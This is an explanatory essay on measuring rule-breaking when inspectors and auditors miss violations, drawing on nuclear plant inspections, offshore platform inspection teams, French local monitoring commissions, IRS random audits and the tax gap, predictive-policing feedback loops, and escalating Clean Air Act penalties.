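Let V be the probability that a plant is breaking a rule when the inspector arrives, and let D be the probability that the inspector finds a violation that is there. If inspectors never report a violation that doesn't exist, a violation enters the record only when the plant is breaking a rule and the inspector notices:

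P(recorded) = V × D

Every other visit produces a clean record:

P(clean record) = 1 − V × D

Clean records come from the share 1 − V of all visits where the plant is obeying the rules and the share V × (1 − D) where the inspector missed violations. Here V and D are the true rate and the recording share from the earlier formula, applied to a single visit.

To estimate V and D, a researcher has to decide which variables could affect each. A plant's age, design and management could affect V. The inspector's identity, experience and time on site could affect D. Some variables may affect both. A larger plant, for example, has more equipment that can fail and more places for an inspector to overlook.

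To estimate the violation rate (V) separately from the detection rate (D), a researcher needs at least one variable that affects only one of them. Suppose the researcher knows only the plants' ages, and inspectors record twice as many violations at old plants as at new ones. Old plants may break the rules twice as often, or inspectors may be twice as likely to find violations there because they expect trouble. V × D is the same either way. But if the researcher also knows who made each visit, and the choice of inspector doesn't affect whether the plant is breaking a rule, then differences in what inspectors record at similar plants must come from D.

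Suppose an agency assigns plants to two inspectors as if at random. Inspector A records violations on 30% of visits and inspector B on 15%. Both are visiting the same mix of plants, so V is the same for both and A must be twice as good at finding violations. But this doesn't determine how many plants are breaking the rules:

| Violations A finds | Plants in violation (V) | Violations B finds | B's clean records that hide a violation |
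|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 50% | 18% |
| 75% | 40% | 37.5% | 29% |
| 50% | 60% | 25% | 53% |

Each row fits the records equally well. The data determine the ratio between the inspectors' detection rates and show that at least 30% of plants are in violation, but they don't determine the detection rates themselves or the exact share of plants in violation.

The ratio can still help an evaluator. If B's rate rises to 30% the next year while A's stays the same, B has probably become more thorough. If both rates rise by a fifth, to 36% and 18%, more plants are probably breaking the rules, unless something such as longer visits has improved both inspectors equally. An agency that replaced B with a second inspector like A would record more violations even if nothing changed at the plants.

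A statistical model can estimate the level only with further assumptions, such as the exact mathematical form of the relationship between a plant's characteristics and its violations. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, object that Feinstein's 1989 results depend crucially on strong assumptions of this kind about factors he could not observe. They consider these assumptions rather arbitrary because economic theory did not guide them.

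Sending a second inspector to check the same plant is a more direct way to estimate the level. *Sequential Defect Removal Sampling* describes a method for complex products such as cars and aeroplanes, in which each inspector marks or corrects the defects found before the next one looks. In a simple version, the first inspector finds 30 defects and a second, equally skilled, finds 10 more. The second found a third as many, so the first must have missed a third of the defects and found two-thirds. That makes 45 defects in all, of which five remain. This works only if all the defects are about equally easy to find. If some are so well hidden that neither inspector could find them, the true total is higher.

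### Feinstein's study of American reactors

Feinstein used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections. He modelled the rate at which violations arose between inspections, allowing for violations that inspectors missed and violations that lasted from one inspection to the next.

When violations persist until they are found, good and bad inspectors can produce the same records. Suppose two plants each develop two new violations between inspections. At the first plant, an inspector who finds half of the existing violations will eventually face four on each visit, find two and leave two. At the second, an inspector who finds a quarter will face eight, find two and leave six. Both record two violations per visit, but the second plant has three times as many left uncorrected. If the better inspector then takes over the second plant, he or she will find four violations on the first visit, and the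 plant will seem to have got worse.

Feinstein studied how detection rates varied among NRC inspectors and ranked the plants by their tendency to break the rules. A ranking based only on recorded violations would favor plants whose inspectors miss more of them. In the example of inspectors A and B, suppose A finds 75% of violations and B finds 37.5%. A plant that is in violation 40% of the time will have violations recorded on 30% of A's visits. A plant that is in violation 60% of the time will have them recorded on only 22.5% of B's visits, so it will rank as more compliant even though it breaks the rules more often.

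He also examined the relationship between undetected violations and abnormal occurrences, which are unusual events that bear on plant safety. Nobody can count undetected violations directly, so this relationship offers a useful test of the model's estimates. If the estimates are good and the rules address real hazards, plants with more estimated undetected violations should have more abnormal occurrences. But such a link wouldn't prove that missed violations caused the events, since poor management could produce both.

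Comparisons between inspectors depend on how the agency assigns them. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) finds that less experienced inspectors of American nuclear plants were disproportionately assigned to plants far from the regional offices. If remote plants also differ in compliance, comparing inspectors mixes differences in V with differences in D. The paper also estimates that doubling an inspector's experience raises the plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. Inspectors may therefore affect how a plant behaves as well as what enters its record. If so, an inspector's identity affects both V and D and can't be used to separate them.

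### Flying weather in the Gulf of Mexico

A better source of variation would change how thoroughly inspectors examine a site without giving the operator a chance to respond. In *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013) used the weather over the Gulf of Mexico as such a source.

The Gulf has more than 3,000 oil and gas production platforms, and the federal offshore regulator must inspect each at least once a year. Inspectors travel by helicopter, usually alone or in pairs. They can issue a warning, order the operator to stop using a piece of equipment, or shut down the whole platform. A shutdown can cost the operator of a large platform more than $900,000 a day.

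Comparing large teams with small ones would be misleading. Operators reported an incident such as a fire, spill or injury in the year after 7.5% of inspections by one person, 8.8% of those by two and 14.6% of those by three. Extra inspectors are unlikely to cause incidents, but the regulator may have sent larger teams to platforms it expected to be worse, a selection effect.

But the regulator also sent larger teams for a reason unrelated to the platforms. Inspectors chose the day's platforms before they knew the flying conditions. If bad weather then closed part of the district, those who had planned to go there joined colleagues flying elsewhere. This happened mainly in the Lake Jackson district off Texas, which became very spread out in October 2003 when it absorbed a neighbouring area. Muehlenbachs and colleagues studied 2,008 inspections there up to September 2010, measuring how much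 wind speed differed between five weather buoys at 8 a.m. on the day of each inspection. A large difference suggested that helicopters could reach some platforms but not others.

They used this difference in wind speeds as an instrumental variable, meaning that it changes the number of inspectors but can affect the sanctions they issue only through that number. When the spread of wind speeds (its standard deviation) rose by one metre per second, the average team grew by 0.062 inspectors, and the estimates imply about 0.016 more platform shutdowns per inspection. Dividing 0.016 by 0.062 gives roughly 0.25 more shutdowns for each extra inspector. The same kind of division turned the effect of being chosen in OSHA's lottery into the effect of an inspection.

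The method fails if the weather affects sanctions other than through the size of the inspection team, for example if high winds damage equipment. The researchers found that neither average wind speed nor wave height predicted sanctions, and that the platforms inspected on days of uneven wind were similar to the others. Uneven wind on the day before or after an inspection, or exactly a year earlier, was not clearly related to team size, so seasonal patterns are unlikely to explain the link between uneven wind and team size.

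Larger teams imposed more shutdowns, the most severe sanction. The estimated increase of 0.25 shutdowns is very large compared with the average of 0.034 per inspection, but it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.48. The estimates for warnings and for orders to stop using equipment were also positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The extra inspector joined at the last minute, so the platform's condition can't have changed in response. In Feinstein's terms, V stayed the same and the additional shutdowns came from D, if D includes both noticing a violation and deciding to punish it. More inspectors can check more equipment. They may also find it easier to resist pressure from platform staff, some of whom reportedly met a proposed sanction with remarks such as "there goes my bonus". A December 2013 version of the paper, *The Effect of Inspector Group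 Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013), supports the second explanation. Inspectors imposed milder sanctions on platforms they had visited more often, although they should have known those platforms' flaws better.

### What the offshore null result can show

Enforcement leads to more shutdowns, but the public cares more about whether there are fewer accidents. Muehlenbachs and colleagues therefore counted the incidents that operators reported in the six and twelve months after each inspection, and found no statistically clear fall.

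The December 2013 version says there is "no evidence" that more inspectors reduced reported incidents. The 2015 revision calls the reductions large but statistically insignificant, and concludes that a deterrent effect is likely. A legislator could draw opposite conclusions from these two descriptions, and neither describes the results well.

The 2015 revision estimates that an extra inspector reduced reported incidents over the next twelve months by 0.120 per inspection, with a standard error of 0.197. The average number of reported incidents was only 0.109. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.51 to a rise of about 0.27, so the data are compatible with an extra inspector eliminating reported incidents or more than tripling them.

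With a standard error of that size, the estimated fall would have to be about 0.39, more than three times the average number of incidents, to be statistically significant. The study would probably have failed to detect an effect even if extra inspectors had prevented every incident at a typical platform, so the null result is almost no evidence that larger teams don't work.

It isn't good evidence that they do work either. Muehlenbachs and colleagues argue that the size of the estimated reductions suggests a deterrent effect. But the six-month estimate is a fall of 0.147 from an average of 0.055, which would leave a typical platform with fewer than zero incidents. Estimates from such noisy data are often far too large in either direction, so their size adds little evidence of deterrence.

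The regulator inspected all of these platforms, so the comparison is between larger and smaller teams and can't show what would happen if inspections stopped. Like the OSHA lottery, this comparison could also miss deterrence at other sites.

This uncertainty weakens the paper's advice to regulators. Muehlenbachs and colleagues calculate that adding an inspector to a team produces about twelve times as many shutdowns as sending that person to inspect another platform alone. They conclude that a regulator that prefers more severe penalties should make fewer inspections with larger teams. But a regulator that wants fewer accidents would also need to know how many accidents those penalties prevent, and how many more would happen at the platforms it no longer visited.

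A bigger sample would reduce the noise, but operators would still be reporting their own incidents. A stricter inspection might persuade them to report more fully, which would hide some or all of any real fall in incidents. Muehlenbachs and colleagues recognise this possibility, but their data can't separate the two effects.

### Better reporting or worse safety in France

Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque faced the same difficulty with French nuclear plants, and they used incidents that nobody can hide to deal with it.

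A single company, EDF, runs all of France's reactors. Plant managers must report any "significant safety event" to the national Nuclear Safety Authority. These events are departures from safety standards, usually with minor consequences. The reactors in the study reported about 13 a year on average. A manager may want to avoid reporting an event because a report can lead to repairs or a smaller bonus. But concealment is also risky. Greenpeace activists invaded the Fessenheim plant in 2014 after it emerged that its managers had understated the seriousness of an incident.

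Since 2006, French law has required each département (a unit of local government) with a nuclear plant to fund a local commission to monitor the plant. Elected officials make up at least half of each commission, alongside environmental groups, plant unions and local experts such as scientists and doctors. The commissions question plant managers and inform the public, but they can't fine anyone. Their budgets ranged from about €4,000 to nearly €200,000 a year. The poorest commissions could barely afford two meetings, while richer ones hired independent experts to measure things such as radioactivity in streams.

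Bizet and colleagues collected 234 yearly observations of 50 reactors between 2008 and 2015. Reactors whose monitoring commissions had less than €50,000 a year reported an average of 13.5 events, compared with 10.6 for those whose commissions had more than €100,000. Better-funded monitoring may make plants safer, but reporting may also have influenced funding. For example, a commission that felt its plant was reporting too little may have asked for a larger budget.

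The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable for the budgets: the error each département had made two years earlier in forecasting its revenue. Such an error may lead officials to reconsider what they give the commission, and it should have nothing to do with how a plant manager reports incidents. That assumption would fail if trouble at the plant had affected local tax revenue. As the researchers describe the variable, départements that had overestimated their revenue later gave the commissions more money, which is also puzzling because one might expect them to make cuts.

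With this method the relationship reversed, and larger budgets led to more reports. The paper gives the effect as a 1% increase in reports for every €1,000 in one passage and for every €2,000 in another, apparently because it draws on two versions of the analysis. When the researchers compared each reactor only with itself over time, an extra €1,000 led to 0.132 more reports a year, or about 1% of the average. This comparison removes lasting differences between reactors, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. When they did not limit the comparison in this way, the increase was 0.057 reports, or about 0.4%, and was significant at the 5% level.

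On the larger estimate, giving a commission an extra €20,000 would raise its reactor's incident count from about 13 to between 15 and 16. Someone judging the commissions by the number of incidents would take the increase as a sign that they had made the plants more dangerous.

To find out whether safety had got worse, Bizet and colleagues looked separately at automatic shutdowns. When a reactor shuts down automatically, it stops producing electricity, so managers can't conceal the event. Effectively all shutdowns are therefore recorded, whatever the commission does. If the plants had become more dangerous, shutdowns should have increased along with other reports. The researchers found no significant change in shutdowns or in the electricity lost to unplanned stops and maintenance, and concluded that managers were reporting a larger share of the events that happened.

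Unplanned use of a reactor's safeguard systems, a second kind of event that is hard to hide, became less frequent as budgets grew. Reactors averaged 0.21 of these events a year, and the estimated fall was 0.028 for every extra €1,000. Bizet and colleagues call this effect small, but at that rate an extra €7,500 would eliminate the events. Either the commissions did improve some aspects of safety, or the estimates are less reliable than their statistical significance suggests.

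The conclusion also depends on shutdowns being a fair guide to overall safety. If managers became more careless about matters that rarely cause a shutdown, more reports could still mean more incidents. Bizet and colleagues acknowledge that they assume care isn't specific to one kind of event. They also assume that managers notice a constant share of what goes wrong. If managers searched harder for problems when under scrutiny, reports would rise even if those managers had always reported everything they found. The records would still become more complete, but through better detection rather than more honest reporting.

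Bizet's earlier abstract, *Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring*, had reported the opposite, that plants declared significantly fewer incidents when commissions had larger budgets. The economist Sylvain Chabé-Ferret discussed a version that found a positive effect and used a different instrument, based on the number of Green party candidates. In *Comment on "Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring"* (Chabé-Ferret, 2017), he worried that budgets might be large wherever there were many big, old facilities, which would have more incidents anyway. Comparing each reactor with itself over time removes much of this problem, but it also produced the less certain of the two estimates.

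Bizet, Bonev and Leveque (2020) used French records going back to 1978 in *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*. They again found that local monitoring significantly increased compliance with the reporting rules and had little or no direct effect on safety.

The French approach needs events that are hard to hide but happen often enough to count. Automatic shutdowns meet both conditions, at about 0.8 per reactor each year. In the Gulf of Mexico, researchers might use serious injuries and deaths, but operators reported only about one for every 90 inspections in the year after an inspection. Researchers there would need many more inspections, or a common event that can be detected without the operator's reports, as a shutdown can from the electricity supply.

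## Tax audits: learning only about the people examined

Inspectors visit every nuclear reactor and offshore platform in the United States, but a tax agency audits only a small share of tax returns. Its records can omit both evasion that examiners miss in the returns they audit and any evasion in the returns nobody examines.

Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) note in *Beyond Ads* that an agency can find out how much tax a return understates only by auditing it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax agency, is more likely to audit returns that look suspicious based on its past data. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. The outcome is known only for the cases someone decided to examine, here by audit, and those cases are not chosen at random.

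The problem also arises in courts and hospitals. Researchers can test a risk score for missed court dates only on defendants whom a judge released, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains. Medical researchers have studied a version of the problem, called verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients they suspect are ill, so judging a cheaper test against those results can give a misleading estimate of its accuracy.

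### Yield per audit

A high yield per audit shows that an agency is good at choosing returns, but it is poor evidence of how much taxpayers in general misreport. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, simulated different ways of choosing 600 returns a year from the same pool of real IRS audits. Random selection yielded $12.7 million in unpaid tax over the whole period, while choosing the returns with the highest predicted yield produced $43.6 million, although the level of misreporting in the pool was the same.

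An agency can raise its average yield by auditing fewer returns. Suppose it audits the 100 most suspicious returns, and the first 50 bring in $10,000 each and the next 50 bring in $4,000 each. The total is $700,000, or an average of $7,000 per audit. If a budget cut stops the second 50 audits, the average rises by 43% to $10,000, but the agency collects $200,000 less. A falling average is also ambiguous, since taxpayers may have become more honest or the agency may have become worse at choosing which returns to audit.

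Statisticians can sometimes correct for selection by giving extra weight to results from the kinds of return that the agency rarely audits. But this works only if every return has some chance of an audit. If the agency never audits a certain kind of return, it has no results to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that it is rarely reasonable to assume every case has some chance of being examined, because some look so clear to the experts that they never examine them. Officials may also choose cases for reasons that don't appear in the data. A return audited because of a tip may differ from an unaudited return that looks identical on paper.

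### The feedback loop

Past audits also influence future ones. Suppose two groups of taxpayers each misreport on 10% of their returns. The agency arbitrarily starts by auditing 60 returns from group A and 40 from group B, picked at random within each group, and finds six cases in A and four in B. If it then divides each year's 100 audits in proportion to the cases found the year before, A gets 60 again and B gets 40. Apart from chance variation, the same split repeats every year, and each year's records seem to confirm that there is 50% more evasion in A.

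Sending most of the audits to the group with more cases widens the gap. If A gets 80 audits and B gets 20, the agency will find eight cases in A and two in B, so A will look four times as bad. If the agency then stops auditing B, it will find no evasion there.

Dividing cases by audits would reveal the mistake here, because the rate is 10% in both groups. But this works only if the agency picked returns at random within each group. If examiners start with the most suspicious returns and work down, they will go further down the list in A, where they have more audits to do. A will then tend to show a lower rate than B, even though the groups are equally honest.

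In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed the same kind of loop in software that directs police patrols. Their model is an urn of red and black balls, where each colour represents one of two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the area it represents and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

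When the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level, whose distribution depends only on the starting number of balls of each colour. If the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, the final share of red follows a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4, which has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Red ends up with less than half in about one run in four. The software doesn't learn that the areas have equal crime rates, however long the police patrol.

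If two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the software ends up sending every patrol to the second area. Ensign and colleagues count this as a failure because they want patrols to be in proportion to crime, which would send about 52% of them to the second area. A tax agency that cares only about revenue might be content to concentrate its audits on the less compliant group, but it would soon have no current evidence about the other one.

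Their correction is to omit some discovered crimes from the data, and to omit a larger share where the police go more often. After discovering a crime, the police draw a second ball and add a ball for the crime only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. In the tax example, a case from A would enter the data 40% of the time and a case from B 60% of the time. A's six cases times 0.4 is 2.4, and B's four times 0.6 is also 2.4, so the two groups correctly look equally honest. An agency could instead keep every case and divide by each group's share of the audits. Six divided by 0.6 and four divided by 0.4 both equal 10. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to be sampled, uses the same idea.

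Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. One of two areas had 56.7% of the drug use, but the uncorrected model eventually sent every patrol there. The corrected model settled on sending close to 56.7% of patrols there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the uncorrected model's error but did not eliminate it. The correction assumes that police discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and it can't help with an area they never visit.

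### Auditing at random

The IRS avoids much of this problem by auditing some returns at random. Its older Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program oversampled groups that the agency expected to evade more, then weighted the results to represent all filers. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, used the programme's audits from four representative districts, covering 2,267 returns for 1982 and 3,050 for 1985. People with their own businesses filed 32% of the 1982 returns in the sample, but weighting reduced their share to 11%. After weighting, examiners found understated income on about two-thirds of returns.

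The later National Research Program (NRP) sorts returns into groups by characteristics such as income and self-employment, and draws at random within each group. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) gives its approximate sample sizes:

| Tax year | Returns in the sample |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006 | 12,800 |
| 2007–2014 | 12,500–14,200 a year |
| 2015 | 14,200 |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year |
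| 2019 | 8,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

From 2006, the IRS pooled three years of audits for each estimate, which partly offset the first big reduction. The IRS attributes the second reduction, in 2016, to declining resources.

Random audits take a lot of staff time because examiners check nearly every line of a return, while an ordinary audit focuses on particular issues. They also cost revenue, since the same examiners could have audited more suspicious returns. In the simulation by Henderson and colleagues, random selection yielded $31 million less than the most lucrative method.

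Random selection also subjects more honest taxpayers to audits. In the same simulation, 53% of randomly chosen returns needed no correction worth $200 or more, compared with 36.5% of those with the highest predicted yield, a difference of about 100 fruitless audits in every 600. Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that a fruitless audit can make people less compliant afterwards.

In return, the IRS gets data that its own suspicions have not distorted. It uses NRP audits, not ordinary ones, to build the risk score that helps select returns for ordinary audits, so a group doesn't get a worse score just because the IRS audited it heavily the year before.

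### The tax gap

The NRP also supplies much of the evidence for the tax gap, the difference between the tax people and businesses owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. For 2014–2016, the IRS estimated that taxpayers owed about $3.3 trillion a year and paid about $2.8 trillion, leaving a gross gap of $496 billion. It expected to collect $68 billion of this through late payments and enforcement, so the net gap was $428 billion.

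The IRS uses random audits to estimate the individual income tax and self-employment tax parts of the tax gap. It weights examiners' findings to represent all filers, then adds an allowance for what the examiners missed. It estimates other parts of the gap in other ways and leaves out tax on illegal income. It gives no margin of error for the total because it can't easily combine the errors from its different methods.

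The IRS's latest projection of the gross tax gap, for tax year 2022, is $696 billion, including $63 billion from people who did not file on time. The net gap was $606 billion, according to Barry Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Johnson, who set up the agency's current research programme, explains that the IRS adjusted results from its 2014–2016 audits to reflect 2022 filing patterns.

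GAO says that projections like the $696 billion estimate generally assume that compliance has not changed, so the increase from $496 billion is not evidence that people became less honest. The share of tax that people paid voluntarily and on time was 85% in both periods, but the second figure largely repeats the first. If stricter enforcement had halved underreporting after 2016, this kind of projection would not have shown it.

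### What examiners miss

A random sample removes the bias from choosing whom to audit, but examiners still overlook income. The IRS therefore estimates how much the best examiner would have found in every case, using detection controlled estimation, the method Feinstein applied to nuclear inspections. For 2014–2016, this raised estimated underreporting of individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For sole proprietors, who often have no employer or client reporting their income to the IRS, it raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

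Feinstein's 1991 study was an early use of the method on tax returns. Earlier versions had assumed that an examiner finds either all the evasion on a return or none. Feinstein's model allowed for an examiner finding only part of it. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 of the returns, and Feinstein estimated a separate detection rate for each of them.

Examiners' detection rates differed widely, even after Feinstein allowed for the kinds of taxpayer they had audited. On average they found about half of the evasion. To estimate total evasion, he divided what they found by the average detection rate. A rate of 51.5%, for example, gives a multiplier of 1.94. His multipliers were 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, so for every dollar of income that examiners found, they missed nearly another dollar. The IRS's adjustment for 2014–2016 implies a similar multiplier of 1.92 (278/145).

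The IRS already had multipliers from a different source. In a 1976 study, examiners reviewed certain returns a second time, using information about the taxpayers that the first examiners had lacked, and found considerably more evasion. The resulting multipliers ranged from 1 to 3.28, depending on the type of income or deduction. Feinstein's method put the 1987 tax gap at $83.7 billion, compared with the IRS's $84.9 billion. Both totals include the same IRS figures for corporations and people who did not file, which makes them look more alike. But the 1982 estimates for individual filers alone were also close, at $47.0 billion and $46.2 billion.

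This agreement makes a multiplier of about 2 more believable, but both methods could miss the same things, such as undocumented cash income that even the best examiner can't find.

Feinstein's results also call for caution. The paper describes the margins on his multipliers, 0.42 and 0.49, as 90% confidence intervals in one place and standard errors in another. If they are standard errors, the 90% interval for 1982 runs from about 1.25 to 2.63. The model also implied that examiners were worse at catching false deductions than hidden income, although deductions usually leave a paper trail. When Feinstein assumed instead that examiners caught every false deduction, the 1985 multiplier rose from 1.96 to 2.77, which would mean about 40% more evasion.

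The comparison between examiners may also be unfair. Examiners may find a larger share of the evasion when there is more of it, perhaps because they search suspicious returns harder. When Feinstein allowed for this, the differences between examiners shrank, and their estimated detection rates ranged from about 40% to 70%.

More recent evidence suggests that even the best examiner in the sample may miss problems in very rich taxpayers' returns. In an IRS pilot, specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the kind of examiner who normally conducts NRP audits both reviewed returns with more than $30 million of income. The specialists generally identified different potential problems. If ordinary examiners never find these problems, comparing those examiners with one another won't reveal what they all miss. The method can also overstate evasion, because an examiner who wrongly alleges it can appear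 unusually perceptive. IRS officials told GAO that they did not know whether their adjustment was too high or too low.

### Combining revenue and measurement

Running random audits alongside targeted ones is expensive, so Henderson and colleagues looked for a way to use the same audits for both purposes. They treated NRP audits for 2006–2014, whose results were already known, as the whole population. Each year, an algorithm received the contents of more than 10,000 tax returns and selected 600 to audit. It received the results only after a delay, as the IRS would, and then had to estimate the average correction for the whole population.

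Their new method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, first predicts how much tax each return understates. It sorts the returns into bins by predicted risk, picks bins at random with better odds for the riskier ones, and picks a return at random within the chosen bin. Because the agency knows each return's chance of selection, it can weight the results. An audited return that had a 10% chance counts as ten returns, and one with a 1% chance counts as 100. This is the same principle as dividing cases by the chance of a visit in the policing example.

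They compared it with choosing the highest predictions every time, choosing mostly the highest with a few at random, and choosing entirely at random. In this table, bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and spread is their standard deviation, both as a percentage of the true value:

| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
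| Highest predictions plus some random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, most revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random only | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found over three times as much tax as random selection and had almost no bias, but its estimates varied much more. An agency can reduce this variation by guaranteeing low-risk returns a higher chance of selection, though it would collect somewhat less revenue.

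Henderson and colleagues argue that many public bodies can't accept estimates that aren't guaranteed to be unbiased. But a method they reject, auditing the returns with the highest predictions plus some chosen at random, is more accurate in the table. Its root-mean-square error, which combines bias and spread, is about 10%, compared with 15% for random selection and 31% for the version of Adaptive Bin Sampling that raises the most revenue. The method uses a statistical model to fill in values for the returns nobody audited, so it gets more information from each audit.

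Their preference is still reasonable for judging enforcement. The researchers could measure the model's bias because they had the result for every return. The IRS would not have those results, and the bias could change whenever it altered the model or taxpayers altered their behaviour. A bias that went from 6% to zero would look like a change in evasion. But a spread of 31% would also hide most changes an evaluator might hope to find. Larger samples would reduce the spread. If it falls with the square root of the number of audits, it would drop from 31% with 600 audits to about 12% with 4,000.

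The simulation used audits that had already happened, so taxpayers could not react to the new way of choosing whom to audit. It also treated the examiners' findings as the truth, so it left out everything they had missed.

### Random auditing since 2019

The IRS has moved in a similar direction. For tax year 2019, it selected half of its 8,000 National Research Program returns by its traditional method and half with the help of artificial intelligence, and it has since used only the new method. For 2021, AI models helped divide returns into groups, from which the IRS drew 1,500 at random so that every return had some chance of selection. It then chose another 2,500 that were more likely to produce a large correction. GAO found that the IRS had committed to the new method without a plan for evaluating it.

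The smaller samples make it harder to measure particular groups. The NRP used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, but it now has fewer than 500 a year. Other things being equal, that more than doubles the margin of error. Smaller samples also weaken the adjustment for missed income, which generally needs examiners who have each audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income. The IRS is considering adding data from ordinary audits to compensate, but this would bring back the selection problem that random audits were meant to avoid.

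The deepest cuts to random auditing came before 2025. In 2024 officials told GAO that they expected to keep the sample at 4,000 returns a year, and Johnson describes the research programme as still in force. The clear change in 2025–2026 is that the IRS has delayed its tax gap estimate for tax year 2023, which was due in autumn 2025. In April 2026 the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told a Senate committee that the agency was reviewing how much of the gap was "addressable". Johnson accepts that a review may be worthwhile but argues that it should not delay the existing series. If the IRS published only the addressable part instead of the full gap, the figure could fall without anyone paying more tax.

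The delay also makes it harder to judge a large increase in funding. In 2022 Congress gave the IRS tens of billions of dollars, partly for enforcement, and by March 2024 it had taken back more than $21 billion. The IRS said it would consider the funding a success if the tax gap became smaller than it would have been without the money. The current projections can't show this because they rely on audits from before the funding began. A proper test would need random audits of later returns and an estimate of how compliance would have changed without the funding. With samples of 4,000, only a fairly large improvement would be easy to detect.

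## Air pollution: escalating penalties and monitored days

The IRS uses past audits to decide which tax returns to examine. Under the Clean Air Act, which the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces with state agencies, a plant's past violations affect both how often inspectors visit and how much the plant pays for its next violation. Using past violations this way may make enforcement more effective, but it also makes the effect harder to measure, because inspectors disproportionately visit plants that already have bad records.

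### How a bad record raises the penalty

In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) tried to estimate what this history-dependent enforcement achieves. Under the system they studied, a plant became a violator when an inspection or its own report revealed a violation, and it remained one until it had resolved all its violations. The EPA could designate plants with serious or repeated violations as high priority violators, which brought more inspections, larger fines and deadlines for fixing the problems.

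Blundell and colleagues describe a large oil refinery in Texas. In 2011 someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak released benzene and other pollutants. The refinery became a high priority violator. When it had a minor release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, it paid double the fine because of that status. It returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

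The averages for 2007–2013 show how steeply scrutiny rose. All figures are per plant per quarter, and the fines include the many plants that paid nothing:

| | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new recorded violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |

High priority violators had new violations recorded about 29 times as often as compliant plants, but they also had nearly five times as many inspections. If all recorded violations were found in inspections, and inspectors were equally thorough everywhere, the extra inspections would explain a factor of about five and worse conduct would have to explain the rest. But inspectors may also look harder at plants with bad reputations, which could explain part of the remaining difference.

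The "in compliance" group includes plants whose status was unknown. According to the EPA, this usually meant that nobody had inspected the plant within the required time and nothing had suggested a violation. Blundell and colleagues counted these plants as compliant, as other researchers have done, so some plants in the data count as compliant even though they had not been inspected on time.

Regulators have several reasons to fine repeat offenders more. Large fines for small infractions can cost a regulator political support, and a plant needs time to fix a problem before a penalty can do any good. The EPA also can't set fines according to each plant's cleanup costs. Escalating fines partly solve this problem, because plants that can clean up cheaply will do so while fines are low, and the rest will have a reason to do so once they become high priority violators.

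### What if fines ignored history?

Blundell and colleagues used more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of 107,705 plants in seven highly polluting sectors. Each quarter in their model, the regulator decides whether to inspect a plant. It then learns something about the plant's performance, records any violation, sets any fine and updates the plant's status. Finally, a plant that is out of compliance decides whether to invest in pollution control.

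In the model, a plant invests when it expects to save more in future fines, inspections and other trouble than the investment costs now. Of the high priority violators that had invested in the previous quarter, 49% returned to compliance, 26% became regular violators and 25% remained high priority violators.

The researchers could not observe these costs directly, so they inferred them from when plants chose to invest. If plants generally invest only when it would save them at least $300,000 in expected fines, an investment must be about as costly to them as a $300,000 fine. Penalties rose more steeply in some regions and industries than in others, which helped the researchers separate the costs of fines, inspections and high priority status. For about 96% of plants, an investment was as costly as a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000.

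The researchers then simulated a system in which regular and high priority violators in the same region and industry, with similar potential to cause harm, paid the same fines. They also removed any other disadvantage of high priority status, such as damage to a plant's reputation. According to the published article, pollution damages would rise by 164% if the regulator collected the same total in fines. To keep damages at their original level, it would have to collect 519% more in fines.

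The August 2019 version of the paper, with slightly different headline figures of 167% and 533%, gives more detail. The money amounts are averages per plant per quarter:

| | Existing system | Equal fines, same total fines | Equal fines, same pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with high priority status | 1.3% | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| Average fine | $300 | $300 | $1,900 |
| Pollution damages | $1.5 million | $4.0 million | $1.5 million |

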